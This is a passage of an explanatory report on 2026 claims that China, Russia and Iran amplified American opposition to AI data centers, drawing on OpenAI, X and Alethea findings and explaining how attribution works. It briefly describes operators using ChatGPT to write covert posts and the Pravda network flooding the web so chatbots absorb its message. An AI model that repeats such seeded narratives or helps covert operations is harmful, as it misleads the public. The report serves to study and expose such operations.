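# Reports of Chinese and Russian anti-AI propaganda beyond the United States in 2026

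## The July 2026 reports and how influence operations are identified

In July 2026, two news outlets reported that foreign governments were trying to turn people against artificial intelligence, and especially against data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on. The New York Times published the first article on July 9. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*, describe an effort by China, Russia and, to a lesser extent, Iran to deepen the American dispute over data centers. A day later, Ionescu (2026) covered the story for the Romanian news site HotNews.ro in *China și Rusia au pornit în SUA o campanie de ură anti-AI*. The article's headline also claimed that similar propaganda was running in Romania.

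That further claim most needs testing because it turns an American episode into an international campaign. To support it, someone would have to show that material in Romania attacks AI or data centers, and then that a foreign state was involved in it.

Companies train and run their AI models in data centers, so a country that cannot build them will struggle to keep up in AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a report on users in the People's Republic of China, describes data centers as a foundation of American technological leadership. A rival government therefore has an obvious motive to slow their construction. Residents have their own reasons to oppose it. They expect higher electricity bills and a strained grid, and they worry about the water used for cooling. Some also object to the noise or the loss of open land. Roth (2026), in *Will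 reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center where they live, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant nearby. Roth's title is a fair question, since people who want a data center built could easily use reports that its opponents sound like Russian television to discredit them.

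### The terms

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from a NATO-accredited research center in Riga and a Ukrainian government center, defines an influence operation as a coordinated set of activities to sway what an audience thinks or does, for the benefit of whoever runs it. Taken literally, that definition covers most advertising, but in the 2026 cases the term refers more narrowly to efforts whose organizers hide who they are or that they are working together.

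The Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments openly back the state broadcasters RT, CGTN and Press TV, respectively. An article from one of these broadcasters may be slanted or false, but no investigation is needed to find out where it came from.

Open outlets and hidden accounts can both amplify a message or grievance, which means spreading one that already exists rather than inventing it. The Times drew on a study by the threat intelligence company Alethea, *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), which treats American opposition to data centers as genuine and the foreign contribution as amplification.

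A content farm is a set of pages or accounts that mass-produce eye-catching posts, usually to earn advertising money. Its owner may post about data centers only because the topic draws clicks. Smith and colleagues also use the term for covert Russian outlets funded by oligarchs, so calling something a content farm doesn't establish who funds it.

Propaganda made with AI is different from propaganda against AI, though headlines tend to blur the two. Propaganda made with AI can be about any subject. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) finds that Chinese and Russian networks have used AI tools since at least 2022, and its examples concern Taiwanese elections, Chinese dissidents, the war in Ukraine and the Paris Olympics. Those operations did not campaign against AI. Propaganda against AI can be written without AI, for example by a newspaper columnist.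 The two are easy to confuse because they sometimes overlap. OpenAI reported, for instance, that some China-linked accounts had a chatbot write posts attacking data centers.

The HotNews article is a good example. Its headline is about a campaign of hatred against AI, but the words in its web address, probably an earlier version of the headline, are about campaigns generated with AI that have already appeared in Romania. A fake video of a Romanian politician could be part of an AI-generated campaign, but it would not be evidence of a campaign against AI.

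Stories about propaganda that targets AI models add to the confusion. Hanhijärvi describes the Pravda network, a Russian group of websites publishing thousands of articles a day that few people would want to read, apparently so that chatbots will absorb them. The operators of such a network want AI to repeat their message, and they don't need to make anyone dislike AI.

### How investigators trace an operation to a state

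Attribution is the judgment that a given actor is behind an operation. Smith and colleagues sort the evidence into technical traces, behavior and context, a scheme that two of them first set out in 2022. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adopts a version of this scheme for the company's analysts. Where an investigation starts depends mostly on what evidence the investigator already has.

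An AI company can see from its account records and prompts what language a user writes in, whether the user connects through a VPN (a service that hides the user's location), and which files the user uploads. OpenAI's investigators noted prompts in Simplified Chinese that asked for posts in English, read work reports that the users had given ChatGPT to edit, and found posts on X that matched ChatGPT's output. The work reports are by far the strongest evidence because they show what the users think their job is. Language and VPN use are weaker evidence, since people also write Simplified Chinese in Singapore and many kinds of people use VPNs.

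Investigators without that access start with public information. A website has a registered name, a server address and usually a security certificate, and public databases record a good deal about each. Some of these details are almost useless on their own. Smith and colleagues give the example of fondfbr.ru, the site of a foundation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The registrar is Russian, the registered owner is a "private person", about 1,700 other sites share the server address, and the certificates come from a free provider that does not check identities. Many harmless sites have the same features. The details are interesting here because investigators already knew from other sources that the site was connected to Prigozhin.

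A second example in the same report is much stronger. After the European Union banned RT and its sister outlet Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, searched for replacement sites. They found new domains that used RT's own name servers (the machines that direct visitors to a site) and sent their visitor statistics to the same Google Analytics account as known RT sites. Someone unconnected to RT has little reason to do either. The analysts still required at least two technical matches before attributing a domain to RT. Payment records would often be stronger evidence, but outsiders can rarely obtain them.

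Investigators then look for repeated techniques. Operators reuse what has worked, such as imitating the look of a known news site, putting a real journalist's name on an invented story, or posting the same text in many channels within minutes. A story may also appear on sites that supposedly copied it before it appears at its supposed source, which is hard to explain innocently. Analysts record such techniques in a shared catalog called DISARM, with about 391 entries, so that they can compare a new campaign with older ones. This is a good way to tie a new fake to a known operation, such as the Russian one that researchers call Storm-1516, but a poor way to find out who directs it. Anyone who has read the published descriptions can also copy the techniques.

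Language provides similar clues, such as a dialect, an odd idiom or a symbol that only one community uses. Prompts are more revealing than posts because operators write prompts in whatever language comes easily to them, then publish the polished result. Clumsy English has become much weaker evidence because operators now use chatbots to translate.

Finally, investigators compare the content with what a government says in public and ask who gains from it. For data centers, this is the weakest type of evidence. A post that blames data centers for rising power bills matches what Chinese state media say, but it also matches what residents tell their county boards. Content is less useful for identifying an operation's origin the more the operation amplifies existing claims instead of inventing its own. Microsoft adds that several countries often share the same priorities, and that some have run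 "false flag" operations designed to look like another country's work.

No single observer can see an entire influence operation. An AI company can read the prompts given to its own model, but it has to search public sources to learn what happened to the output, and it can't see operators who use other models. A social media platform can see when and from where people logged in to its accounts, but not to accounts on other platforms. Outside researchers can follow a story from site to site and measure how far it spread, but they can't see the person behind it. They also have less data than before, because platforms restricted access in 2024 and 2025. Intelligence services may know the operator's name but keep it secret to protect a source.

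The public therefore has to take much of what is reported on trust. Smith and colleagues complain that platforms announce attributions without the technical data behind them, so outsiders can't judge the method. Outsiders also can't check the prompts behind an AI company's attributions. OpenAI is also an interested party, since it depends on data centers and its report deals partly with a smear campaign against the company. This doesn't imply that its investigators got the facts wrong, but it does make a second source with a different view of the same accounts very useful.

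### What "likely" and "linked to" commit an author to

Because the evidence is this patchy, careful authors state how probable their attributions are. Smith and colleagues compare several scales for doing so. On the British government's scale, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent. On an older American scale they include, "likely" means roughly 60 to 79 percent, so an author who uses the word that way expects to be wrong about 20 to 40 percent of the time.

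Many authors add a confidence level to show how strong their evidence is. Microsoft takes its wording for these levels from US intelligence practice. High confidence generally means that the judgment is based on good information, though it could still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated, and low confidence means that it is questionable or fragmentary.

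OpenAI repeatedly uses "likely" in its claims about where the users were, whom they worked for and whether accounts on X were fake, but it never defines the word. Readers can safely take it to mean "more probable than not", but probably not much more than that.

"Linked to" is vaguer still. A writer who uses it claims some connection without specifying whether that is a contract, a shared server or a habit of reposting the same articles. Alethea uses "coordinated" for its own assessment that somebody planted and spread material in ways that do not look spontaneous. Its definition does not cover joint planning by Moscow and Beijing, though readers could easily take the word to mean that.

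Linking an operation to a government takes more evidence than linking it to a country. An attribution may identify only the territory the operation came from. With better evidence, it may identify an organization, then that organization's ties to a government, and occasionally the individuals involved and the authority they worked under. Smith and colleagues combine these levels of attribution with a ten-step scale of state responsibility that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. The scale starts with states that prohibit the activity and try to stop it. In the middle are states that ignore it, encourage it, shape it with informal support, or coordinate it with practical help. The scale ends with states that order the work or have their own staff carry it out. Evidence for the middle steps is often circumstantial, and proof of an order is usually in private or classified records.

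An influence operation can come from China without having been ordered by Beijing. OpenAI judged that one group of users likely worked for a private company with provincial government clients, and said it could not establish which institution a second group belonged to. A provincial government is part of the Chinese state, so "state-linked" is a reasonable description of the first group if OpenAI is right. But prompts and posts will seldom show whether a provincial official who buys social media work is carrying out an instruction from the capital, guessing what the capital would like, or using up a budget.

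### How Chinese and Russian operations usually differ

The Chinese Communist Party's first concern is to stay in power. Hanhijärvi traces much of its work abroad to that concern, such as its efforts to improve China's image, gain a say over the international agenda, and silence critics, including emigrants. Russia wants to regain its hold on the former Soviet region and weaken trust in Western institutions. Confusion alone can weaken that trust, so Russian outlets can tell different audiences contradictory stories. A June 2025 study by CEPA, a Washington think tank, draws a similar contrast, in which Russia is often openly disruptive and China is subtler, relying on economic leverage, state media and sympathetic foreign voices over the long term. Since about 2019, however, Chinese operations have become somewhat more like Russia's, growing more aggressive and more covert.

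China and Russia outsource much of the work, which is a large part of why attribution is hard. Those working for China include technology companies and influencer agencies under party direction. Russia uses contractors such as the Social Design Agency, whose staff produce fake news sites in bulk, and its agencies compete and duplicate each other's work. According to Hanhijärvi, most AI-assisted operations from either country have drawn few real readers. However, leaked documents show that Russian operators count Western press coverage as a measure of success, so a campaign that nobody noticed may benefit most from an alarmed article about it.

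It is less clear whether the two governments work together. CEPA finds no clear evidence of active collusion between their media and concedes that it is hard to tell, but then insists that the similarity is more than coincidence. Hanhijärvi concludes that Chinese and Russian actors appear to echo each other only when their separate interests align. That seems the safer reading for data centers, because both governments would be glad to see the United States build fewer of them, which is enough to produce similar articles without any contact between their writers.

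## The China-linked accounts found by OpenAI and X

On June 10, 2026, a month before the Times article, OpenAI published a detailed account of a covert Chinese campaign against American data centers. Its investigators had banned two clusters of apparently related ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. OpenAI named the clusters "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs".

Only the Data Center Bandwagon accounts attacked data centers. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, an OpenAI official told reporters that the company had apparently not seen a China-linked operation use its models in that debate before. The activity was already several months old by then, and NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* places it in the previous winter.

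### Comics about an electricity auction

The operators prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, using VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from China, and posed on social media as Americans from a variety of backgrounds. They asked for short comments and pictures for an American audience, all arguing that data centers and AI use so much electricity that ordinary families end up paying for it.

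The material was oddly technical for propaganda. In some prompts, the people running the accounts asked ChatGPT for comic strips about prices in a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power plants promise, for a fee, to be available when demand peaks in a future year. They took their facts from a real regional newspaper. They told ChatGPT to blame the higher prices on peak demand, and the peak demand on data centers and AI applications, and to end with the effect on household bills.

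OpenAI did not name the grid operator, but several of the posts linked to local coverage of PJM, which runs the largest grid region in the United States. PJM's auction for 2027/2028 hit its price cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day and still fell short of the company's reliability target, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. At that price, a megawatt of promised capacity costs about $122,000 a year. PJM's independent market monitor has blamed data centers for a 75.5 percent increase in power costs across the region, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts that amplified US data center electricity price*. The people running the accounts used fake identities to repeat a real complaint that was supported by real figures.

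The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition to US data* (2026) describes the operators' cartoons of executives and robots carrying bags of money while "ordinary people" bear the costs. The operators also had ChatGPT add captions to generic images of the electricity market. Likely fake accounts on X then posted the results with hashtags such as #datacenters, #capacityauction and #datacentersuccess. Few Americans probably browse #capacityauction, and #datacentersuccess doesn't fit posts attacking data centers.

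The New York Times described a strip in which a tycoon smokes a cigar and clutches bags of cash. According to the Times passage that Slashdot reproduced, the strip looked as if a Maryland news outlet had published it. OpenAI does not mention any imitation of a newspaper and reports only that the X accounts posted their pictures alongside links to real news stories.

One post that X later published as an example shared an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. The site's owner, David Higgins II, denies in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* that he paid for the promotion or knows who runs the accounts. If the Times meant the same outlet, the imitation may have been only an AI-made cartoon next to a real link, which a hurried reader could mistake for the paper's own work. That would be less deceptive than a forged newspaper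 page. Neither OpenAI nor X has published enough to show whether this is what happened.

### The work reports

According to OpenAI, the operators were likely a social media team at a private technology company with provincial government clients. Its main published evidence is the paperwork they gave ChatGPT. They asked the chatbot to write and edit work reports, and they uploaded a separate document that set out their objectives, their strategies for influencing public opinion and their plans for accounts that platforms would not detect.

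According to OpenAI's summary of the work reports, the team wanted believable accounts that would last. It planned to draw larger audiences in its target regions with attractive visuals, and to keep the accounts running by predicting what the platforms would punish.

One report dealt only with Facebook and drew on a study of the site's groups, pages, hashtags, advertising tools, recommendation system and reporting mechanisms. It proposed giving each account a believable daily life, starting with posts about lifestyle, current affairs and professional matters, and then having the accounts interact so that a message would seem to spread naturally. It also proposed buying Facebook advertisements at the same time and continually testing topics and formats. Finally, it called for keeping backup accounts and running the accounts separately, so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

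The operators also used ChatGPT for routine tasks. They asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and had it extract usernames, add or remove links and format data for worksheets.

The conclusion that this was a professional team seems sound, because people who post out of conviction rarely write up their objectives or fill in worksheets. The other conclusions are harder to check. OpenAI published no excerpt from the documents, named neither the company nor a province, and did not explain which evidence pointed to provincial clients. It also gave no confidence level for its use of "likely". It was even more cautious about the connection to the Communist Party, writing only that the activity "appears consistent with" a commercial industry that supports the party's priorities in steering public opinion.

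The Facebook plan is also limited evidence, because it states only what the team intended to do, and the people who wrote it had an interest in impressing a boss or a client. OpenAI reports that the team posted on several platforms, but the data center posts it reproduces are all from X, and it does not describe any Facebook campaign about data centers.

### Chinese speakers abroad

The same team also targeted overseas Chinese, in work that had little to do with AI. The operators asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li" who runs a widely read X account from Italy, and then for short comments insulting him. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. OpenAI had previously caught a person associated with Chinese law enforcement targeting Li in a similar way. The operators also tried to harass the political commentators Lu Yiheng and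 Xu Chi and an X account called @SydneyDaddy1.

In another effort, the operators tried to get a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to criticize the country more. They posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors, and had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber encouraging the former officer to talk about American policy failures and expose the country's "dark side". OpenAI thought the tactic was new. Its advantage is that a real person with a real audience does the criticizing, and the fake accounts only have to encourage them.

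These side jobs strengthen the attribution in the data center case, because many people complain about electricity prices but few outside the Chinese state and its contractors have a reason to order insults against Li in bulk. They also make the cluster look less like a dedicated campaign against AI, since its operators seem to have had several assignments, including American data centers. That assignment was probably not a minor one, because OpenAI says US audiences were the primary target.

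### Tech and Tariffs

OpenAI could not identify the institution behind the Tech and Tariffs accounts. Its best clue was that the operators used the vocabulary of people connected to China's public security system when they asked for risk assessments of protests, school-bullying incidents, petitioners, traffic enforcement and crowd movements in Shanghai. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", the common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with coordinated comments.

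Their main theme was technological competition between the United States and China. They produced short comments and cartoons accusing Washington of using tariffs to dominate technology and set the world's rules, and they mentioned AI alongside rare earths, 5G and new energy. The cartoons were supposed to show President Trump but never Xi Jinping or anything Chinese. Axios describes one in which Trump wears "America First" trousers and swings a mallet labeled "Tech Dominance" into a wall labeled "Global Future".

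The operators also ordered batches of comments attacking the United States and Israel, some of them antisemitic, and harassed Chinese dissidents. They asked ChatGPT to design a system to watch "key persons" on social media and collect their posts. The chatbot replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but gave no ideas for collecting it.

The complaint in the cartoons was that America wanted to control advanced technology. That is almost the opposite of telling people the technology is bad for them, so none of this was a campaign against AI.

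A related group of X accounts attacked OpenAI itself. From late 2025 they posted variations on a story that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data and damaged their lives. OpenAI calls the claims entirely false. It had weaker evidence for these accounts than for the cartoons, because none of them appeared to have posted ChatGPT text that investigators could match to prompts. Investigators relied on the accounts' behavior instead. The accounts repeatedly interacted with the X accounts that posted Tech and Tariffs material, and reposted a ChatGPT-written claim from them about American intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting it dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them all without OpenAI's help. OpenAI judged that the two groups were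 likely one network, which is reasonable, but it inferred this from a handful of interactions.

OpenAI compares the smear to a 2022 campaign in which a Chinese network of fake accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas. The network later attacked a Canadian and an American rare earths company. Researchers who studied that campaign thought it aimed to hurt competitors in an industry that China dominates. OpenAI adds that China's leaders had named rare earth materials as a priority in a five-year plan shortly before those attacks. It says they also raised the status of AI in their recommendations for the next plan shortly before the attacks on ChatGPT.

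The resemblance between the targets is interesting, but the timing adds little evidence. Beijing had been publishing ambitious AI plans since 2017, so almost any date in the past several years would have come after one.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published no count of the accounts it banned, the posts they made or the people who saw them. It found no evidence that Data Center Bandwagon achieved meaningful "breakout", meaning spread beyond the operation's own accounts. It said that most Tech and Tariffs posts drew little or no visible engagement, and that no genuine account with a large following repeated the claims about stolen ChatGPT data.

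OpenAI also rated the activity on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread. Its report mentions Category One, the rating for activity on a single platform with no breakout, only in the part about Tech and Tariffs. Tom's Hardware applies that rating to the data center posts, while CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 1 and 2. The 2 probably belongs to Data Center Bandwagon, since OpenAI describes it as active on several platforms. OpenAI found no sign that Americans outside the network had taken up its posts.

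Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such operations, drew the same conclusion in a call with reporters. He said the debate about data centers already existed and the operators were trying to interfere in it. "We didn't see any signs that they succeeded," he added, according to NPR. OpenAI needs data centers and could have benefited from a more frightening result, so its statement that it saw no signs of success is more believable than a claim of success would have been.

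This campaign failed, but there may be others. OpenAI calls it ironic that the operators used an American chatbot to criticize American AI, and says it doesn't know why they did. Earlier in 2026, it reported that China's plans for such campaigns emphasize Chinese models running on local machines, which OpenAI cannot monitor.

### X's 200 accounts

On August 27, 2026, X announced that its safety team had investigated suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations and found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 fake or automated accounts under common control. X said about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". Their posts blamed data centers for higher household electricity prices and a strained grid, and some included AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense.

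X linked only 200 of the farm's 200,000 accounts, or 0.1 percent, to the campaign against data centers. Citing the larger number as the size of that campaign therefore overstates it a thousandfold. X's figures suggest that the other accounts were used for other purposes.

X did not reveal how often the accounts posted, so posts about data centers may have made up more or less than 0.1 percent of the farm's output. The other 199,800 accounts might have promoted a different political message, sold fake followers or done nothing. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta asks whether the 200 accounts formed a dedicated campaign or were one theme in a much larger spam operation, and X has not answered. Even 200 accounts could reach many people if they had large followings, so judging their effect requires knowing who saw the posts.

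X published no such figures. Its only evidence was the announcement and some sample posts. It did not list the accounts, name an operator or explain why it suspected China. X also did not make clear what it had done about the farm, saying only that it suspends accounts that break its rules on authenticity. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reported that it was unclear whether X would suspend or delete the accounts, and that X did not respond to a request for comment.

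X released much more when it was called Twitter. DiResta, who analyzed such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalls that in October 2022 the company gave outside researchers the posts of six fake networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the American midterm elections. The researchers counted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84 percent, had received no likes. Outside researchers can't make that calculation for the 200 accounts because X has not released their posts.

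#### An outside check

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, supplied some of the missing information within a day. He noticed the hashtag #capacityauction in X's screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson system that keeps data from suspended X accounts. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts and found that they had received no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. The Next Web quotes his conclusion that "no real humans" had seen the posts about data centers. X's announcement about them had 3.2 million views.

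Linvill's check covered 59 of the 200 accounts, about 30 percent, and the rest may have used other hashtags or found more readers. His search for a single hashtag probably also missed some posts by those 59, because it found 90, or about 1.5 per account, while he reports two or three per account. Business Insider received his spreadsheet, but The Next Web had not reviewed it. People can view a post without liking or replying to it, so "no real humans" slightly overstates his data, though it's a fair guess for new accounts that X removed almost at once.

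DiResta notes that such networks often use some accounts to write posts and others to boost them, which makes simple counts of likes misleading. The 59 accounts' posts lacked engagement, so if the accounts belonged to a network with some 199,800 others, those others apparently did not like their posts.

#### One operation, reported twice

Linvill also recognized some of X's examples from OpenAI's report and called the two cases "very, very clearly connected". Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* and TechSpot (2026) reported the overlap too, and TechSpot found at least two images that OpenAI had already published in June. The hashtag, subject and winter dates also match.

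As far as anyone outside X can tell, the August announcement concerned mostly or entirely the same short burst of activity in January that OpenAI had described in June. It was therefore not evidence of a new wave of Chinese posts, and a list of Chinese operations against data centers should count the two disclosures as one operation.

X's announcement makes it somewhat more likely that the accounts came from China, but it adds nothing new about who ran them or who paid for them. X did not say why it suspected China. If it relied only on its own login records, its suspicion would independently support OpenAI's conclusion, but its staff could have started from OpenAI's report.

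X is no more neutral than OpenAI. Its owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that depend on data centers, so he stands to gain if the public comes to see opposition to data centers as foreign-made. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. That's a good reason to want X's data, but not to assume that X made up the accounts, some of which Linvill found independently. X also called the debate legitimate and did not describe any of the posts' claims as false. The more serious problem is that X didn't say how far the posts spread, and many readers guessed wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, told its readers that the campaign had failed.

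### Romania and the rest of Europe

Neither company reported any targets in Romania. OpenAI did not mention the country or the Romanian language, and X described only posts about American policy.

The one small lead on Europe in OpenAI's report is that the Tech and Tariffs operators asked for content in Italian, as well as in Japanese and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. OpenAI says the operation sought an international audience and accused the United States of isolationism, domineering behavior and betraying its allies for profit. It does not say which of these messages the operators requested in Italian, whether anyone posted the Italian content or whether any of it concerned AI. Italian readers were probably an intended audience for anti-American material, but the report contains no evidence that anyone tried to turn them against data centers.

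The Data Center Bandwagon operators asked for content in English and Chinese. They tried to insult Li, who lives in Europe, but they targeted him because he criticizes the Chinese government. Their posts about electricity discussed prices on an American grid. X has never described what the other 199,800 accounts posted, so it is unclear whether any of them wrote for Europeans.

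## State media, content farms and the Alethea report

Much of the other foreign material about data centers came from outlets that are open about who owns them, unlike the fake accounts in the OpenAI and X cases, which hid their origins. The main inventory of this material is a study that Alethea published on July 9, 2026, the same day as the Times article that drew on it.

Analysts at the Washington-based company used its monitoring platform, Artemis, to track state media, suspicious accounts and AI-generated posts from January to June 2026. They sorted their findings into three layers: state media, covert operations and "AI slop", which is AI-generated content that anonymous pages produce cheaply and in bulk. Alethea revised the study on August 4, and some of the changes matter.

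### What the state outlets published

RT ran a segment titled "Is resistance futile" about towns fighting data centers, and an article that called the American buildout a bubble about to burst. Its social media channels also shared clips of the American commentator Tucker Carlson, whose claims are more extreme than anything Alethea quotes from RT's own staff. Carlson claimed that data centers were meant for "micromanaging population" and would leave towns with "no power left for residents".

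The Chinese outlets that publish in English mostly wrote about money. China Daily ran the headline "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing", and CGTN made an AI-generated segment on the same subject. Another state outlet published satellite pictures of a data center in Gainesville, Virginia, and said AI development threatened Americans' physical and financial well-being. That example comes closest, among the Chinese ones, to a direct appeal to people who live beside a data center. The big Chinese-language portals, such as Sina and Tencent, told readers in China that the American buildout was failing.

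In Iran, the news agencies Mehr and Fars linked data centers to pollution. Some Iranian outlets called the buildout a form of militarization and claimed that American data centers had ties to Israel. Others described the buildout as a reckless race between great powers, or treated the public backlash as a failure of the Trump administration.

Alethea thinks the three countries' messages largely converge on one idea, that America hoards power and water for its elites while ordinary people suffer. This describes the Russian material well. It fits the Iranian complaints about coal smoke and Israel less well, and hardly fits Chinese articles about how well China is doing.

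### Seven hundred mentions

According to Roth, the Times reported Alethea's finding that state media in China, Russia and Iran had mentioned data centers about 700 times in the first half of 2026, sometimes in material aimed at Americans. This is the most widely repeated figure, but it does not appear in the version of the study that Alethea first posted on its website. Alethea included it in the August version, with an average of about four mentions a day.

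Four mentions a day is very little for the state media of three countries. Apart from Portal Kombat, a Russian-linked network of websites, Alethea's list for this layer names seven outlets: RT, CGTN, China Daily, Global Times, Mehr, Fars and Press TV. If those seven produced all 700 mentions, each brought up data centers about once every two days. If other state outlets contributed, the average was even lower. Data centers were a major American political story throughout those months, and any foreign newsroom covering the United States would have had trouble avoiding them.

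It is also unclear what Alethea counted. In its August summary, Alethea says the 700 mentions pushed "anti-data-center narratives", but in a table further down it calls them only mentions of data centers, which could include a favorable report about a new computing hub in Inner Mongolia. Alethea does not define a mention either, so one could be an article, a social media post or each appearance of the phrase.

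Portal Kombat, the Pravda network that Hanhijärvi describes, makes this worse. Alethea lists it among the state media even though its sites do not openly belong to a government. The sites mostly republish other people's material, and 700 items would be less than a day's output for the network. One article could account for dozens of mentions if Alethea counted the copies, but the list is misleading if it left them out.

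Alethea separately counts about 46 Chinese state media articles that celebrated China's computing buildout and contrasted it with American failure. Of the two headlines it gives as examples, one, from the state broadcaster CCTV, is about growth in China's "smart economy", and the other credits China's reliable supply with powering the expansion of AI worldwide. Judging by those headlines, this is propaganda in favor of Chinese AI. Alethea concludes that such stories serve to strengthen the government's legitimacy at home. It does not state whether the 46 are among the 700. If they are, they make up about 6.6 percent.

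The 700 mentions' share of these outlets' work is known only roughly. The blogger Andy Masley writes in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that the Times described the mentions as a small fraction of each country's AI coverage. They must be an even smaller fraction of everything the outlets published, since the outlets also cover other subjects. Masley thinks much of the alarm about data centers is misplaced, so he has no obvious wish to protect their opponents.

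Alethea published no useful baseline for the 700 mentions. It could have counted the same outlets' mentions in 2025, to see whether their interest rose faster than the American press's, or counted mentions by a broadcaster from a country that has no quarrel with Washington. If the BBC mentioned American data centers as often as CGTN did, for example, the count would not be evidence of a Chinese strategy. Without such a comparison, the mentions are good evidence that state outlets noticed the dispute but weak evidence that anyone ordered them to inflame it.

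### True stories with a slant

There is better evidence on whether the articles were true. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, traced many of Alethea's examples to American journalists and researchers. Pro-Kremlin accounts circulated thermal-camera footage from the public broadcaster PBS showing how much heat data centers give off. Chinese stories about household electricity bills repeated concerns that Reuters, the Brookings Institution and the New York Times itself had already published. Chinese articles about delays in the American buildout repackaged reporting from the Wall Street Journal.

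Richards distinguishes disinformation, which is false content created and spread on purpose to mislead, from malinformation, which is true information shared to do harm. Some definitions of malinformation also require exaggeration or missing context. Richards finds that most of Alethea's examples are closer to malinformation, and that many would not meet the stricter definition. Alethea does not dispute this. It told Richards that foreign actors often don't fabricate falsehoods, probably because they have realized they don't need to.

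The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers*, published in April 2026, quotes at some length from several similar, earlier articles by the same outlets. China Daily's article about skyrocketing bills relied on Aaron Pacitti, an economics professor at Siena University in New York State. A CGTN video from October 2025 called data centers "a major devourer of energy" but also blamed higher prices on America's aging grid and the cost of rebuilding it, making it more balanced than some American coverage. RT described campaigns to ban data centers in Maine, New York, South Carolina and Oklahoma. Fars, which has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, wrote that data centers were keeping old coal plants open past their planned closing dates.

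None of those passages is plainly false, and the slant is mostly in what the outlets leave out. As the Washington Free Beacon points out, the Chinese government offers subsidies of up to half the energy costs of data centers in China, while its English-language outlets warn Americans about the burden of powering theirs. It matters more whether a source hides its identity than whether its facts are wrong, because readers who know who owns China Daily can allow for its slant, but readers of a fake American account can't, even if it posts the same facts.

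Some of the examples go beyond slanted coverage. The Portal Kombat sites wrote that "hastily built techno-warehouses" were "stealing" water and electricity from rural and suburban communities, presenting a dispute over planning and prices as theft. Alethea gives no support for the Iranian claims about Israeli links. Its August version adds the ChatGPT comic strip, which raised a real complaint but which China-linked operators reportedly passed off as the work of a Maryland news outlet. The most elaborate fabrications in the study are two fake news stories by the Russian operation Storm-1516, both about a data center in Armenia.

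The Alethea report is about American opposition to data centers, but its main example of covert Russian fabrication comes from the Caucasus. Storm-1516 has targeted Americans before, and its past campaigns have reached US lawmakers, according to Alethea. It could do the same with data centers, but the report gives no example of this.

### Portal Kombat and Rybar

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed Portal Kombat in February 2024. The network has hundreds of sites in dozens of languages. Alethea found it spreading a message called "Data Centers against Humanity" through channels aimed at Western readers.

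This is probably the study's best lead for anyone looking for similar propaganda in Europe, because such a network can translate articles at almost no cost. But Alethea does not say which languages the message appeared in or how many of the sites carried it, and neither version of the study mentions Romania.

The other Russian example is Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel that Western authorities have linked to a US-sanctioned, state-owned Russian industrial conglomerate. Its post "America against data centers" described humming warehouses, floodlights that burn all night, rising bills and strained water supplies, mostly the kinds of complaints that might be raised at a county planning meeting.

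Rybar also dismissed OpenAI's June findings about the China-linked accounts and argued that the American resistance was "organic". Alethea interprets this as an attempt to discredit accusations of foreign interference in advance, including any that might be made against Rybar. That motive is plausible, particularly since investigators had earlier caught Rybar using ChatGPT for its own influence operations. Rybar was largely right that the opposition is homegrown, as OpenAI and Alethea both accept. But it was wrong to treat this as refuting OpenAI's findings, because an organic movement can still attract fake accounts from China.

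Alethea argues that Rybar's interest in data centers indicates that Russia now ranks the subject with immigration and elections as a way to divide Americans. It points out that before the 2024 election, according to the State Department, Rybar created an X account called "TEXASvsUSA" to exploit the standoff between Texas and the federal government over the border. Alethea's conclusion is a lot to infer from one Telegram post. Alethea doesn't report a similar account aimed at Americans about data centers, or say how many people read the post.

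### Pages with American names

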